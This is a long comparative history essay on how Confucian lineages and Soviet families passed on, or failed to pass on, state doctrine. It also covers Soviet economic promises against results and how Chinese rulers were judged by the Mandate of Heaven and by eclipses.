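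The number of honoured widows is a slightly better measure of what families valued, because relatives had to nominate them. But officials then checked each case, and a family with an educated member and good connections was more likely to succeed. The Qing government paid 30 taels of silver towards a memorial arch. Property mattered too, since a widow who remarried lost her claim to her husband's land. Carlitz (1997), in *Shrines, Governing-Class Identity, and the Cult of Widow Fidelity in Mid-Ming Jiangnan*, links the Ming cult of faithful widows to governing-class identity. The number therefore partly measures how close a county's leading families were to the state.

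Kung and Ma tried to address reverse causation by using each county's ancient Confucian sages as an instrument for its temples. The sages lived between 500 BC and AD 550, so Qing rebellions could not have affected where they lived. But their home counties might still have differed in other ways. Qufu, for example, where Confucius lived, was also the seat of his descendants, who had a hereditary title and large estates from the state. The instrument makes it unlikely that peace alone produced the temples, but it does not show whether belief or state support kept the peace.

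Chen and colleagues tested the same two measures, temples and chaste widows, in their famine study. Neither reduced cannibalism during droughts, while the effect of genealogies remained. They conclude that earlier research may have overestimated the effect of Confucian norms on violence. Their result does not refute Kung and Ma, because people may have had different reasons for not eating the dead and for not attacking the government. Lineage aid is also unlikely to explain peace in Shandong, which had far fewer genealogies than the south-east.

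Confucian ideas could also encourage revolt. Rulers could claim the mandate of Heaven to justify their rule, but rebels could argue that Heaven had withdrawn it. Scholars read solar eclipses, among other omens, as warnings to the ruler. Ponticelli and his co-authors use eclipses to explain where rebellions broke out, and find that counties with more past rebellions took a larger part in the 1911 Revolution.

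Confucian teaching did not make China peaceful overall either. Rowe (2014), in *Violence in Ming-Qing China*, thinks the country was probably as violent as any historical society. Research cited by Chen and colleagues found fewer homicides per head in China than in north-western Europe in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, but this may still be compatible with Rowe's view, because homicide rates leave out most deaths in wars and rebellions.

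### When lineages worked against the state

The loyalty that made lineages useful to the state also helped them resist it. Many southern lineages paid land tax through accounts in the names of long-dead ancestors, so a magistrate could not easily find out who owned which field. Matsubara's *Fictitious Ancestors, Fictitious Land, and Fictitious Governments* describes such legal fictions in Qing South China, where lineages kept ancestral property separate from what households lived on. Elders often required members to bring disputes to them before going to court, which saved the magistrate work but also hid much of what happened in the villages from him.

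Lineages also fought each other over land, water and graves, especially in Fujian and Guangdong. Some used income from their estates, which also supported poor relatives and paid for honouring ancestors, to hire fighters and to pay men to confess to killings that others had committed. In 1766 the governor of Guangdong asked the emperor to break up large ancestral estates because their income was paying for feuds and lawsuits.

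Dincecco and Wang argue that lineages became a danger to the dynasty only when local elites stopped trusting it to protect them. Before 1850, landowners usually fled from rebels to a walled city and waited for imperial troops, often leaving poorer relatives behind. China's defeat in the First Opium War then damaged confidence in the government, and the Taiping rebels threatened the lives and land of the rich. The emperor reluctantly let the gentry raise militias. In one Hunan county the gentry paid nearly 90% of the cost, and militia leaders were almost always lineage leaders.

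To test this argument, Dincecco and Wang compared the locations of 1,184 battles in peasant rebellions with the number of genealogies compiled in 2,372 counties. From 1000 to 1849, each additional battle in a county was associated with 7–10% fewer genealogies in the same half-century. The relationship reversed in the Taiping period, when each additional battle between 1850 and 1869 was associated with an increase of more than 50% in genealogies from 1830–49 to 1870–89. In the forty years before the war, the number of genealogies had followed the same trend in counties that later saw fighting as in other counties.

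These figures fit the argument, but families also had reasons unrelated to defense to compile genealogies after so deadly a war. They had to work out who was still alive and replace books that had burned. Dincecco and Wang themselves cite evidence that lineages stressed rebuilding their records after a crisis. Earlier rebellions may also have reduced the number of genealogies by destroying them or by leaving families without the time and money to write new ones. The history of the militias is better evidence that elites had turned to their lineages for protection.

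The link to the fall of the Qing is even weaker. Counties with more genealogies in 1890–1909 were more likely to have a local group that declared independence in 1911, even after allowing for Taiping battles and examination quotas, but the effect is very small. The published coefficients imply that 50% more genealogies raised the chance by about half a percentage point. (Dincecco and Wang give about 0.2%, apparently because they used the wrong kind of logarithm.) Lineage militias had also helped to save the dynasty in 1864, and it lasted almost another half-century. The militias probably did more to move military power into the provinces than to make people want a revolution.

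Lineages outlasted both the examinations and the emperors. They kept most of their land until the Communist government's land reform around 1950, and the habit of helping relatives survived the reform. Jiarui Cao and colleagues, whose work Chen and colleagues cite, found that strong clans saved lives in the famine of 1958–61, under a government hostile to Confucianism. Zhao told Sixth Tone that the one-child policy later destroyed the culture of large families. Lineages could therefore keep Confucian family practices alive for decades without state support, but they could not make the state keep teaching the doctrine.

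## Whether Soviet families passed on the doctrine

Chinese fathers taught Confucian duties partly because those duties strengthened their own authority. Soviet parents had much less to gain from teaching Marxism-Leninism. In *The House of Government* (2017), the historian Yuri Slezkine argues that the doctrine died out because the Bolsheviks never brought the family under their control, and so never passed their faith on to their children. Surveys of refugees and emigrants suggest instead that Soviet young people supported the system when it gave them a better life than their parents had, and lost interest when it stopped doing so.

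### Slezkine's argument

Slezkine compares the Bolsheviks to millenarian sects, religious groups that expect the present world to end soon and a perfect one to replace it. In his account, Christianity, Islam and Mormonism all began this way. When the new world failed to arrive, they became churches, with habits of belief that children could inherit without sharing the founders' excitement. The Bolsheviks expected communism in their own lifetimes, or at the latest in their children's. They took power while they still believed this, and Slezkine thinks they never found a way to pass their faith on to their children.

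He blames the Party's neglect of the family. The Party supervised its members at work and taught their children at school, but paid little attention to what people said, read or celebrated at home.

Slezkine's evidence comes from the House of Government, a block of 507 flats that the state built for senior officials across the river from the Kremlin. The first tenants arrived in 1931, and by 1935 there were 2,655, according to Rothwell's review of his book for the London School of Economics. Many heads of household were Old Bolsheviks, who had joined the Party before the revolution. Slezkine spent twenty years interviewing former residents and reading their letters and diaries.

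In the interview *Socialism in one apartment complex* (Slezkine and Tirons, 2018), Slezkine describes fathers who came home at three in the morning and mothers who mostly had their own professions. Grandmothers, governesses and maids did much of the child-rearing. Many of the maids were peasants who had fled collectivisation, and some of the grandmothers were devout Christians or Jews. Nobody checked these carers' politics, and inspectors who visited the building went straight to the cellar to see the workers there.

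Soviet parents read Pushkin, Tolstoy, Gogol and Dickens aloud and put off Marx and Lenin until the children were older. Slezkine thinks these books taught an outlook that conflicted with the society the parents were building. A boy in an educated Chinese family also grew up reading old books, but those books contained the official doctrine, and knowing them could earn him a degree.

The children admired their fathers and thought they lived in the best country in the world. In the purges of 1937–38, about 800 residents lost their homes and the state shot 344 people, but Slezkine found that hardly any of the children turned against socialism at the time. Most of those who survived the war went to good universities and joined the Soviet elite. They kept their parents' loyalty but did not expect history to reach its final stage.

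### What reviewers disputed

The historian Sheila Fitzpatrick, writing in the London Review of Books, thinks the book does not make clear why the children had lost their faith by the Brezhnev years (1964–82). They had kept it through the terror and the war, and Khrushchev's reforms had briefly revived their hopes. If the cause was an upbringing on Tolstoy, it took unusually long to have an effect. She suggests the long disillusionment of the Brezhnev period as a possible cause.

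Fitzpatrick also doubts that Bolshevism failed to become a church. Stalin's system of the mid-1930s had fixed ceremonies, ranks and texts, and looked to her much like the institutions that other disappointed sects had built. In 1946 the émigré sociologist Nicholas Timasheff described this shift to settled institutions, which Trotsky had complained of earlier. She does not accept that all Bolsheviks were waiting for the end of the world, since Lenin's wife, Nadezhda Krupskaya, for example, seems to her too practical for that.

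Benjamin Nathans, in The New York Review of Books, objects that the theory cannot explain why some sects become churches while others die. Slezkine also shows little interest in economics, which most histories of the Soviet collapse put first. Rothwell points out that Slezkine makes claims about the whole country's conversion but includes few peasant voices.

The choice of families adds to this problem. Slezkine told Tirons that he wrote about people whose descendants he could find or who had left personal papers. Families that kept diaries and owned shelves of European novels were probably more bookish than most officials' families, and certainly more bookish than most Soviet families. The building is good evidence of what happened in the homes of some convinced believers, who should have been the most likely to pass on the doctrine, but it cannot show how the other 160 million Soviet citizens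 raised their children.

### How the state tried to change the household

The Bolsheviks set out to remake the family. Their 1918 family code recognised only civil marriages, gave children born outside marriage the same rights as others, and let either spouse divorce without giving a reason. It also banned adoption, partly because its drafters thought the state would bring up orphans better than families could. They expected public canteens, laundries and nurseries to take over most housework and eventually leave the family with little to do.

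The state could not afford any of this on the scale it needed. In 1922, after war and famine, several million children were homeless, but children's homes held only about half a million. In 1926 the government allowed adoption again. A new code that year let one spouse register a divorce in the other's absence, and Moscow soon had about one divorce for every two marriages.

Stalin's government decided to rely on the family instead. A law of June 1936 banned most abortions, set fees of 50 roubles for a first divorce and 300 for a third, and provided grants to mothers with seven or more children. In 1944 another law moved divorce into the courts and stopped unmarried mothers from claiming support from their children's fathers. Stalin's successors legalised abortion again in 1955 and made divorce easier in 1965.

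These laws were mostly about births and stable homes. A 1968 law did require parents to raise their children in the spirit of the "moral code of the builder of communism", twelve principles from the Party's programme, but the authorities rarely enforced such duties. They were more likely to punish parents for teaching a rival faith. In the early 1960s courts took children away from some Baptist and Pentecostal families.

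Nathans asks why Bolsheviks who deported or killed millions of supposed class enemies were so much gentler with the family, and wonders whether the men among them realised how much they would lose. Cost is a simpler explanation, since parents fed, housed and minded children without pay. The Qing had saved money in the same way, but a Qing father who punished a disrespectful son was also enforcing the official doctrine, while a Soviet father got no extra authority from Marxism.

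In the villages, where most people lived until about 1960, the state attacked the household's property more than its beliefs. Collectivisation, which began in earnest in 1929, took the land and most of the livestock from some 25 million peasant households, so a father no longer had a farm to leave to his sons. Families kept a small plot and usually a cow, and still had to work together to eat. Many peasants came to associate the doctrine with losing their land and with the famine of 1932–33, which killed more than five million people.

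Religion survived better than the Party had hoped. In the census of January 1937, 57% of people aged 16 and over who answered the question on religion said they were believers, even though they were speaking to an official of an atheist state. The government suppressed the results. Many of these believers had grown up before the revolution, so the figure is better evidence of how hard it was to change adults' minds than of how well parents taught their children.

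The Party relied mainly on youth organisations to reach children without going through their parents. The Pioneers, founded in 1922, honoured Pavlik Morozov, a village boy who had supposedly denounced his father and whose relatives were said to have murdered him for it in 1932. Fitzpatrick cites his case to dispute Slezkine's claim that the Party stayed out of the home. But the legend is poor evidence of how children behaved. Slezkine writes that almost no children in the House of Government renounced their arrested parents, and that few came under pressure to.

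The Party also tried to replace religious ceremonies. In the 1920s activists held "Octoberings" instead of baptisms, and some parents chose names such as Vladlen, from Vladimir Lenin. Octoberings had mostly died out by the 1930s. Officials tried again under Khrushchev, and in 1959 Leningrad opened a Palace of Weddings, which other cities copied.

Nathans writes that the state never devised communist rituals that meant much to people. This is truer of birth and death than of marriage. Many families kept baptising babies and praying over their dead, often because a grandmother insisted, but the state wedding palaces were popular. Couples liked the grand rooms and music, and registering there gave them access to scarce goods such as rings. Afterwards many laid flowers at a war memorial, a custom that had more to do with remembering the family's war dead than with Marxist doctrine.

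East Germany had more success with socialist rites. By the 1960s about nine in ten of its 14-year-olds went through the *Jugendweihe*, a secular alternative to confirmation at which they pledged themselves to socialism. After 1990 many families kept the ceremony but dropped the pledge. A state can evidently create a family custom that outlasts its doctrine, so better Soviet rites might not have done much to pass on Marxism-Leninism.

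### What refugees and emigrants said

In two large American surveys, former Soviet citizens described their lives in the USSR. The Harvard Project on the Soviet Social System questioned Second World War refugees who had chosen not to go home, and the Soviet Interview Project questioned people who emigrated to the United States a generation later. *Politics, Work and Daily Life in the USSR* (Millar, 1984) collects the second project's first results and compares them with Harvard's.

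| | Harvard Project | Soviet Interview Project |
|---|---|---|
| When | Early 1950s | 1983–84 |
| How many | Almost 3,000 questionnaires | 2,793 interviews (79% of those selected) |
| Who | Mostly Russians and Ukrainians | Mostly Jews from large cities |
| Period they described | Mainly the 1930s and early 1940s | Mainly the late 1970s |
| Most supportive of the system | The young and well educated | The old and less educated |

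The earlier survey found that under Stalin, the people who had gained most from the system supported it most. The later survey found that by the late 1970s, those with the best education, jobs and housing were instead the least satisfied.

In Millar's volume, the political scientist Brian Silver measured emigrants' support for six Soviet institutions by asking them to place their former views on a seven-point scale. The emigrants had not rejected everything Soviet. On free state medical care, 52% chose the most pro-state answer, and 38% did so on state ownership of heavy industry. On farming, however, 59% chose the answer most in favour of private control, and only 8% fully supported the permits that people needed to live in big cities.

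Silver combined the answers into two scores, one for state control of the economy and one for putting society's rights above the individual's. Both scores were lower at each higher level of education in every age group, including people who had been near the end of their careers.

Younger people also gave less support to the Soviet position on both state control of the economy and individual rights. Silver then allowed for how satisfied people were with their material lives. Among people with the same education and satisfaction, the gap between young and old over the economy was too small to distinguish from chance, but the gap over individual rights remained. Disappointment with material life may therefore explain why the young were less supportive of state control of the economy, but they seem to have had other reasons as well for valuing personal freedom more.

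His colleague Donna Bahry studied people's behavior and found that nearly three-quarters of those born after 1925 had joined the Komsomol, the Party's youth league, a much higher share than in older generations. Yet this younger group was also about twice as likely as their elders to have joined strikes, protests or unofficial study groups, or to have passed on banned writing, which suggests that they were less loyal to the Party. Only about 12% of all respondents had done any of these things.

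Bahry also found that people with a relative who had been arrested for political reasons were more likely to defy the authorities, so families could evidently pass on a grievance. The children of the House of Government had reacted differently at first, but they had grown up among people who did well under the Soviet system, and most of them later did well under it again.

### How far to trust people who left

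Neither sample represents the Soviet population. *Soviet Interview Project, 1979-1985* (Millar, Anderson and colleagues, 1987) says its sample can represent, at most, European adults in large and medium-sized cities, which leaves out the villages and most of Central Asia. The economist Joseph Berliner warns against using the share of emigrants who accepted Soviet norms to estimate the share of the population that did.

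Comparisons between groups of emigrants are safer. If everyone who left was, say, a point more critical than those who stayed, the survey would still measure the difference between young and old accurately. But younger emigrants gave political motives much more often, while many older ones had followed their families. The survey may therefore have compared unusually discontented young people with fairly typical old ones, which would exaggerate the gap.

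Bahry found that the young and educated were more defiant both among emigrants who had decided to leave and among those who had gone along with relatives, and among both Jews and non-Jews. Her figures for Komsomol membership also resembled those from a Soviet study of factory workers, in which 52% of the older generation and 71% of the younger had belonged. These checks make the age gap more believable, although the Soviet study does not show what members thought.

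The link with education is harder to check. Soviet universities and employers discriminated against Jews, so educated Jews had a particular reason to be disappointed. Surveys inside the Soviet Union, which became easier to conduct in its last years, gave mixed results. Sociologists in St Petersburg found that graduates were less keen than non-graduates on detailed planning and equal wages. But Ada Finifter and Ellen Mickiewicz surveyed the country in 1989 and found that better-educated people were more likely to hold the state responsible for citizens' well-being.

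The Harvard sample had the opposite weakness, because its members hoped to stay in the West and had good reason to sound anti-Soviet. Even so, most of those born after the revolution said they had not wanted to leave the Soviet Union in 1940, which makes the evidence of support among the young more convincing.

### What families did pass on

Some families kept their pre-revolutionary outlook and social position throughout the Soviet period. *The estate origins of democracy in Russia* (Lankina, 2021) traces today's Russian middle class to the estates, the legal categories the tsarist state assigned to its subjects. The most important for the book's argument are the *meshchane*, townspeople ranked below the merchants, including small traders and craftsmen. The revolution abolished the estates, but the new state needed teachers, doctors and engineers, and families that already valued education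 were well placed to supply them. *2023 Citation Recipient* (ASEEES, 2023), a prize citation from the American association for Slavic studies, says these educated groups "in some ways thrived" under communism.

In *The Two-Pronged Middle Class*, Lankina and Libman found that districts where more *meshchane* had lived before the revolution had more competitive politics and freer media after communism. They distinguish this older middle class from the one the Soviet state created quickly through its schools and factories.

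This correlation is between places and does not track particular families from one century to the next. Towns with many *meshchane* also had more schools, trade and newspapers, which could have had lasting effects even if every family had moved away. The outcome measured is also democracy rather than belief in Marxism-Leninism. Lankina's work is better evidence that the revolution failed to level Russian society than that parents secretly taught their children liberal politics.

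The economist Alberto Alesina and his colleagues reported in 2020 that Chinese people whose grandparents had belonged to the elite before the Communist revolution earned 16% more than others and had spent over 11% longer in education. The grandparents had lost their land and often their rights, so inherited property cannot explain most of this advantage. Alesina's team found signs that families had passed on skills, values and useful connections. If so, parents can teach a great deal under a hostile government when those lessons help their children succeed.

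Soviet parents had the same incentive, but it seldom led them to teach Marxism-Leninism. A child needed good marks in mathematics, wide reading and perhaps a private tutor. Schools and universities taught the doctrine as a compulsory subject, so parents had no need to add to those lessons.

### Whether the doctrine failed at home or in practice

In both surveys, the children's generation disagreed with their parents' generation about the Soviet system, which suggests that upbringing was not decisive. In the Harvard interviews, people who had grown up before the revolution were the most hostile to the system, and the generation they raised was the most favourable. By the second survey, thirty years later, that favourable generation was old, and the next generation was the most critical.

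Bahry attributes both changes to the same habit. In both periods, young people judged the system by what it was doing for them, while their elders compared it with the past. Under Stalin, a peasant's son could become an engineer, whereas by the 1970s an engineer's son could expect to stay at his father's level, in a slowing economy. His parents remembered hunger and war and thought life had improved, but he had no such memories to compare it with.

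The link with education supports the same conclusion. Under Stalin, better-educated people supported the system more than others did. By the late 1970s they supported it less than others did, even among people old enough to have studied under Stalin. If the two samples are comparable, some of the system's early supporters changed their minds during their lives, which parents' failure to teach their children cannot explain. The comparison is shaky because most respondents in the second survey were Jewish, while few in the first were, and the surveys did not ask all the same questions.

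Disappointment therefore probably contributed more to the decline than weak transmission did. Slezkine's argument is more useful for explaining why the doctrine was so vulnerable to it. Confucian families kept honouring their ancestors and obeying their elders through famines, lost wars and changes of dynasty because these practices were useful to them whoever ruled. Few Soviet families had a comparable reason to keep up Marxism-Leninism in bad years, so the Party had to win over each generation with results.

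## Material promises and who was blamed when they failed

The Soviet Party made increasingly exact promises to its citizens. In 1961 it promised in print to overtake American output per head by 1970 and to give every family a flat by 1980, and it missed both dates. Chinese emperors also had to deliver results, and their subjects blamed them for famines, floods and even eclipses. But failure in China discredited an emperor or a dynasty, while the Soviet Party had tied its right to rule so closely to its doctrine that failure counted against both.

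### How the promises gained numbers and dates

Soviet constitutions described what the country had already achieved, while Party programmes set out what it would achieve next. The programmes of 1903 and 1919 named goals, such as the end of private ownership, but gave hardly any quantities or dates.

This began to change in 1938, according to *Building communism by numbers*, by Fokin, Pivovarov and Brandenberger. Dmitry Manuilsky, an official of the Communist International, wrote a draft with 32 production targets, including overtaking American output of steel and electricity by 1955. He also promised free bread, then free vegetables, milk, meat and eventually clothes. Peasants would get stone houses with running water and telephones. Stalin was less hopeful, and twice wrote "Ha-ha-ha" beside a passage from Engels predicting that the state would wither away.

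The war with Germany interrupted this work. In July 1947 four teams under Andrei Zhdanov, a senior Party leader, produced new drafts in four days. They promised a forty-hour week, an end to the housing shortage, no income tax for workers, and higher output per head than the main capitalist countries in about twenty years. When one member ranked education, health and cinemas first, the state planning chief asked, "first cinemas and sanatoriums, and then bread?" Zhdanov died in 1948 and the Party shelved the project.

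Stalin published none of these drafts, so citizens could not hold him to them. Fokin and colleagues think the Party may have held back partly because it could not revise a published timetable without admitting failure. Stalin did announce long-term targets for heavy industry in a speech in February 1946. He wanted the country to make 60 million tonnes of steel a year within about fifteen years, and in 1960 it made 65 million. This success probably made the next targets look more believable.

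Nikita Khrushchev revived the programme in 1958. About a hundred economists, philosophers and statisticians worked on it at a sanatorium outside Moscow, taking most of their figures from a plan that ran to 1980. When Khrushchev read the manuscript in April 1961, he dictated 46 pages of changes. He warned against promises that "we will not be able to keep", but insisted on overtaking the United States in output per head by 1970.

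The newspapers printed the draft Programme on 30 July 1961. Editors reported that by mid-September almost 44 million people had attended meetings about it and 29,070 letters had arrived, many with requests for better pensions and housing. Although the Party organised much of this discussion, a large part of the population learned the Programme's target dates from it. A Party congress adopted the Programme on 31 October.

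### What the Party delivered

Two CIA papers, *Economic Implications of Khrushchev's Speech on the Party Program* (1961) and *The New CPSU Program* (1986), list the main targets. The table compares some of them with the results. The figure for output per head comes from the economic historian Angus Maddison, who put the Soviet Union at about 35% of the American level in 1960, 37% in 1970 and 35% in 1980. Most of the other results are official Soviet figures.

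| Promise | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Output per head above the American level | 1970 | 37% of the American level |
| Working week of 34 to 36 hours | 1970 | about 41 hours |
| 250 million tonnes of steel a year | 1980 | 148 million |
| 690–710 million tonnes of oil a year | 1980 | 603 million |
| 30–32 million tonnes of meat a year | 1980 | about 15 million |
| A comfortable flat for every family | 1980 | a quarter of urban households still without one |
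| The foundations of communism | 1980 | postponed without a date |

The Wilson Quarterly (1985) reported that 20% of urban Soviet households shared flats in 1980 and another 5% lived in factory dormitories. Housing had still improved greatly. According to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Housing Construction under Khrushchev*, more than half of Leningrad's flat-dwellers in 1965 lived in communal flats, where as many as four families shared a kitchen and bathroom. Leningrad was worse than most cities, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but tens of millions of people did move into homes of their own.

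Between 1960 and 1980, Soviet oil output quadrupled, steel output more than doubled and meat output rose by about 70%. A government that had promised only steady improvement could have called this a success, but the Party had published higher targets, so it counted as a failure.

Some setbacks came very early. In 1962 the government postponed planned income tax cuts. It also raised meat prices by 30%, which set off the strike in Novocherkassk. The 1963 harvest was so poor that the government had to buy about 11 million tonnes of wheat and flour abroad.

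### Whether the Soviet Union could have caught up

A short calculation shows that the promise for 1970 was out of reach from the start. If two economies grow at steady rates, the poorer one needs roughly this long to catch up:

years = ln(*R*) / (*s* − *a*)

Here *R* is the richer country's output divided by the poorer country's, *s* is the poorer country's growth rate, *a* is the richer country's growth rate, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the richer country produces twice as much and the poorer one grows five percentage points faster. ln(2) is about 0.69, so catching up takes 0.69 / 0.05, or about 14 years.

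In its 1961 paper the CIA put Soviet industrial output at 42% of the American level, so *R* was 2.38. The Programme called for industry to grow by 9–10% a year, and the analysts assumed 4.5% for the United States. The formula gives 17 years for Soviet industry to catch up, or 19 if growth compounds once a year. This agrees with the analysts' estimate that Soviet industry would reach two-thirds of the American level by 1970 and draw about equal in 1980. By 1970 Soviet industry would have matched only American output in 1960, so Khrushchev's date would have been nearly right for total industrial output if American industry had stopped growing.

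Output per head was a harder target. The CIA later estimated Soviet output per head at 38% of the American level in 1964 and found no sign that it had been catching up since 1960, so 38% is a fair starting point. The table below assumes the two populations grew at the same rate.

| What the calculation assumes | *R* | Gap in growth rates (points) | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total industrial output, growing as planned | 2.38 | 5 | 17 | 1977–78 |
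| Output per head, at the growth rates of the 1950s | 2.63 | 3.25 | 30 | 1990 |
| Output per head, at the Programme's target for national income | 2.63 | 5.15 | 19 | 1979 |
| Output per head, at the growth rates of 1961–65 | 2.63 | 0 | never | – |

To catch up with the United States in ten years, Soviet output per head had to grow almost ten percentage points a year faster than American. If the American rate was 2%, the Soviet rate had to be about 12%, more than twice what it was in the 1950s. Even if the Party had met its own target for national income, the Soviet Union would have caught up about nine years after the 1970 date.

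The promise of the world's highest living standard by 1980 also conflicted with the plan. Heavy industry was to grow faster than consumer industry, and the CIA calculated that consumers would receive a smaller share of output in 1980 than in 1961, when they received 60%. Even if the Party met every target, the average Soviet citizen in 1980 would live slightly more than half as well as the average American had in 1960.

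The analysts did think the industrial target "might well be reached", but this proved too optimistic. The CIA's *USSR Falters in Economic Growth Race with the US* (1965) reported that Soviet growth had fallen from about 6.5% a year in the 1950s to 4.5% in 1961–65, while American growth had risen to the same rate. Since the American economy was twice as large, the absolute gap widened. Comparisons between rouble and dollar economies are uncertain, but the analysts believed theirs favoured the Soviet side because they had not fully allowed for the poor quality of Soviet goods.

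Slower growth in investment explains much of the Soviet slowdown. In the 1950s investment grew by 12–13% a year, about twice as fast as the economy, and this could not continue once the armed forces, agriculture and housing also needed more resources. Noren, in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, reports that productivity growth slowed too. Output per unit of labour and capital in industry rose by nearly 5% a year from 1954 to 1960 but only about 2% a year from 1961 to 1963. By 1984 the CIA expected the whole economy to grow by roughly 2% a year, and in its model no ordinary change of policy made much difference to that rate.

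### What the 1986 edition removed

Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964 and soon stopped talking about overtaking America. They disowned some of the Programme's claims in 1966, and under Leonid Brezhnev the Party taught that socialism would last a long time before communism arrived. But the Party left the Programme in force. Brezhnev ordered a revision only in 1981, after its last deadline had passed, and Mikhail Gorbachev completed it in March 1986.

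The new edition called communism the Party's "ultimate goal" but set no date for it, and dropped the numerical comparison with the United States. It promised a flat to "practically every" family by 2000. The Party, which in 1961 had looked forward to the end of private farming and the withering away of the state, now accepted private plots and called for a stronger state. The CIA thought that postponing communism would make reform easier, because under communism there could be no markets or private ownership of production.

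Gorbachev's edition still contained testable promises. National income was to double by 2000, which required growth of about 4.7% a year. According to Noren, the CIA's forecasters expected less than half that rate.

In its new programme, the Communist Party of the Soviet Union (CPSU, 1986) maintained that the years since 1961 had confirmed the main theoretical propositions of the old one. The Party attributed past failures to the "personality cult" and to "subjectivist, voluntaristic" errors, which readers understood as references to Stalin and Khrushchev. The CIA identified a third passage, about neglected economic problems, as criticism of Brezhnev.

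### Whether broken promises cost the Party its believers

People remembered the promises. A popular joke around 1980 was that the Party had promised communism for that year and delivered the Moscow Olympics instead. During the public discussion of the new edition, many citizens wrote to the authorities that they doubted the promise of a flat by 2000 because the Party had missed its earlier housing targets. These letters are the most direct evidence that an old failure made a new promise harder to believe. But people who write letters about housing are usually those who still lack it, and they could doubt a housing target without rejecting Marxism-Leninism.

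Brian Silver's survey of emigrants, from the previous section, also suggests that disappointing results mattered, but he asked about housing, goods and jobs rather than the Programme. People could have been just as disappointed if the Party had never published a deadline.

The timing also fits poorly with a strong version of the argument. The 1970 and 1980 target dates passed without a wave of protest in the Soviet Union. In 1961 the CIA expected most citizens to feel that they "never had it so good" and to be at least complacent, and this seems to have been roughly right for perhaps fifteen years. Public support gave way in the late 1980s, when incomes, censorship, policing and comparison with richer countries were all changing at once.

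The evidence that economic failure changed minds is better for the elite. In 1983 the sociologist Tatyana Zaslavskaya argued in a confidential paper, which soon leaked abroad, that growth had slowed because the system of economic management was out of date. She blamed institutions that the Party had treated as the core of socialism, rather than bad leaders or bad harvests. According to the CIA, Soviet specialists on Eastern Europe warned after the Polish crisis of 1980–81 that the same could happen at home without reform, and the chief editor of the Party's theoretical journal replied that Soviet society was too advanced for such a crisis. In July 1991 the Central Committee approved in principle a draft programme that no longer treated Marxism-Leninism as the Party's only source of ideas.

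These people were reacting more to the slow growth they could see in the statistics than to the promises of 1961. Fokin and colleagues argue that the Programme also made reform harder, since any leader who cut consumption to pay for investment, or let prices rise, would break a written commitment. This is plausible, but the violence that followed the 1962 price rise gave later leaders a further reason for caution, and they would probably have feared raising meat prices even without the Programme.

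### How Heaven judged Chinese rulers

Chinese rulers also depended on what political scientists call performance legitimacy, in which people accept a government because it delivers results. In China this rested on the Mandate of Heaven, which a bad dynasty could lose. The Zhou kings used it to justify overthrowing the Shang in about 1046 BC. In the fourth century BC the philosopher Mencius made it central to Confucian politics. He taught that a ruler holds the mandate only while he cares for his people, and that Heaven sees through the people's eyes. When a king asked whether a subject might kill his ruler, Mencius replied that a tyrant was an outcast and no longer a ruler.

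At least one emperor found this threatening. In 1394 Zhu Yuanzhang, the former rebel who founded the Ming, ordered scholars to cut 85 passages from the *Mencius* that candidates studied. The full text was back in use within about twenty years.

An emperor showed his care for the people mainly by feeding them. The Qing government ran granaries in nearly every county. They bought grain when it was cheap and sold, lent or gave it away in bad years. For much of the eighteenth century they together held more than 30 million *shi*, roughly two million tonnes. Officials also inspected damaged fields, cancelled taxes and handed out rations by a fixed procedure. The system decayed after 1800, and a drought in northern China killed some nine to thirteen million people between 1876 and 1879.

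Flood control was an even older duty. According to legend, Yu the Great earned his throne by draining a great flood. The Yellow River carried so much silt that its bed rose above the surrounding plain, so only constant work on the dikes kept it in place. The river broke through the dikes in 1344 and flooded farmland for years. In 1351 the Yuan government conscripted about 150,000 labourers to move the river back, and a rebel sect recruited among the angry workers. The revolt that followed led to Zhu Yuanzhang's victory and the end of the dynasty.

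These duties were concrete, but no text specified how much hunger, over how many years, meant that a dynasty had lost the mandate of Heaven. In practice, people knew it had lost the mandate only after a rival had defeated it. The famine of the 1870s killed more people than any Soviet peacetime disaster, yet the Qing ruled for another thirty years.

### Eclipses and rebellion

A solar eclipse was the most serious of Heaven's omens because the sun stood for the emperor. *Eclipses and the Memory of Revolutions* (Miao, Ponticelli and Shao, 2021) describes how Emperor Wen of the Han issued an edict blaming himself after two eclipses in consecutive months. Later emperors followed his example, and often also cut taxes, pardoned minor offenders or raised examination quotas to calm their subjects.

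Eclipses provide an unusually clean test of whether people acted on such beliefs. A famine might cause a revolt through hunger alone, but an eclipse does not affect the food supply, and its path does not depend on a region's wealth or politics. Miao and colleagues compared NASA data on the paths of total eclipses with 1,806 rebellions under the Qing, controlling for lasting differences between counties and for events that affected the whole empire in a given year.

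Counties in the path of a total eclipse were about 17.5% more likely to have a rebellion that year, with no effect in the years before or after. The result did not change after accounting for famines, natural disasters, tax relief and trends within each province, and it was stronger where Confucianism was more widespread. The proposed explanation is that eclipses helped discontented people coordinate, since everybody in the county saw the same sign, knew what it meant and knew that their neighbours did too.

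The estimate is less certain than the number of rebellions suggests. A single eclipse darkened many counties on the same day, so the data contain far fewer independent events than counties. The compilers of local chronicles had also studied the books that linked eclipses to bad government, and may have recorded unrest more carefully in eclipse years. Rebellions were rare, averaging about seven a year in the whole empire, so most counties in the path of an eclipse had none.

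If the result is right, a Chinese ruler was in one respect more exposed than a Soviet one, because people could blame him for events nobody could control. But rebels who read an eclipse as Heaven's judgment on the emperor were using Confucian teaching, and had no reason to give it up if they won.

### Why the next dynasty restored the doctrine

In the 1980s, the philosopher Jin Guantao and his wife, Liu Qingfeng, built a theory of Chinese history around this point. They called imperial China an "ultrastable system", a term from cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems. An ultrastable system responds to a severe shock by reorganising itself until it is stable again.

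In Jin's account, Confucian doctrine held together three layers of society: the emperor's officials, the local gentry and the lineages. Over several generations officials became corrupt and large landowners took over small farms. The government lost revenue, peasants revolted and the dynasty fell. The collapse removed the old officials and ruined many of the great landowners, which reduced corruption and the concentration of land for a while. The surviving scholars and lineages still knew how the system was supposed to work, and they rebuilt it for the next emperor.

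Confucians kept their doctrine after a collapse because, as Jin puts it, "ought" could not be challenged by "is". Confucian books described how rulers and subjects should behave. They also led people to expect disaster after bad behaviour, so the collapse seemed to prove the teaching right.

The theory is weak as a general law because it makes two thousand years of changing institutions look more uniform than they were, and because the three and a half centuries of division after the Han are a long time for an ultrastable system to recover. But the claim about blame can be checked against what people wrote and did after a dynasty fell.

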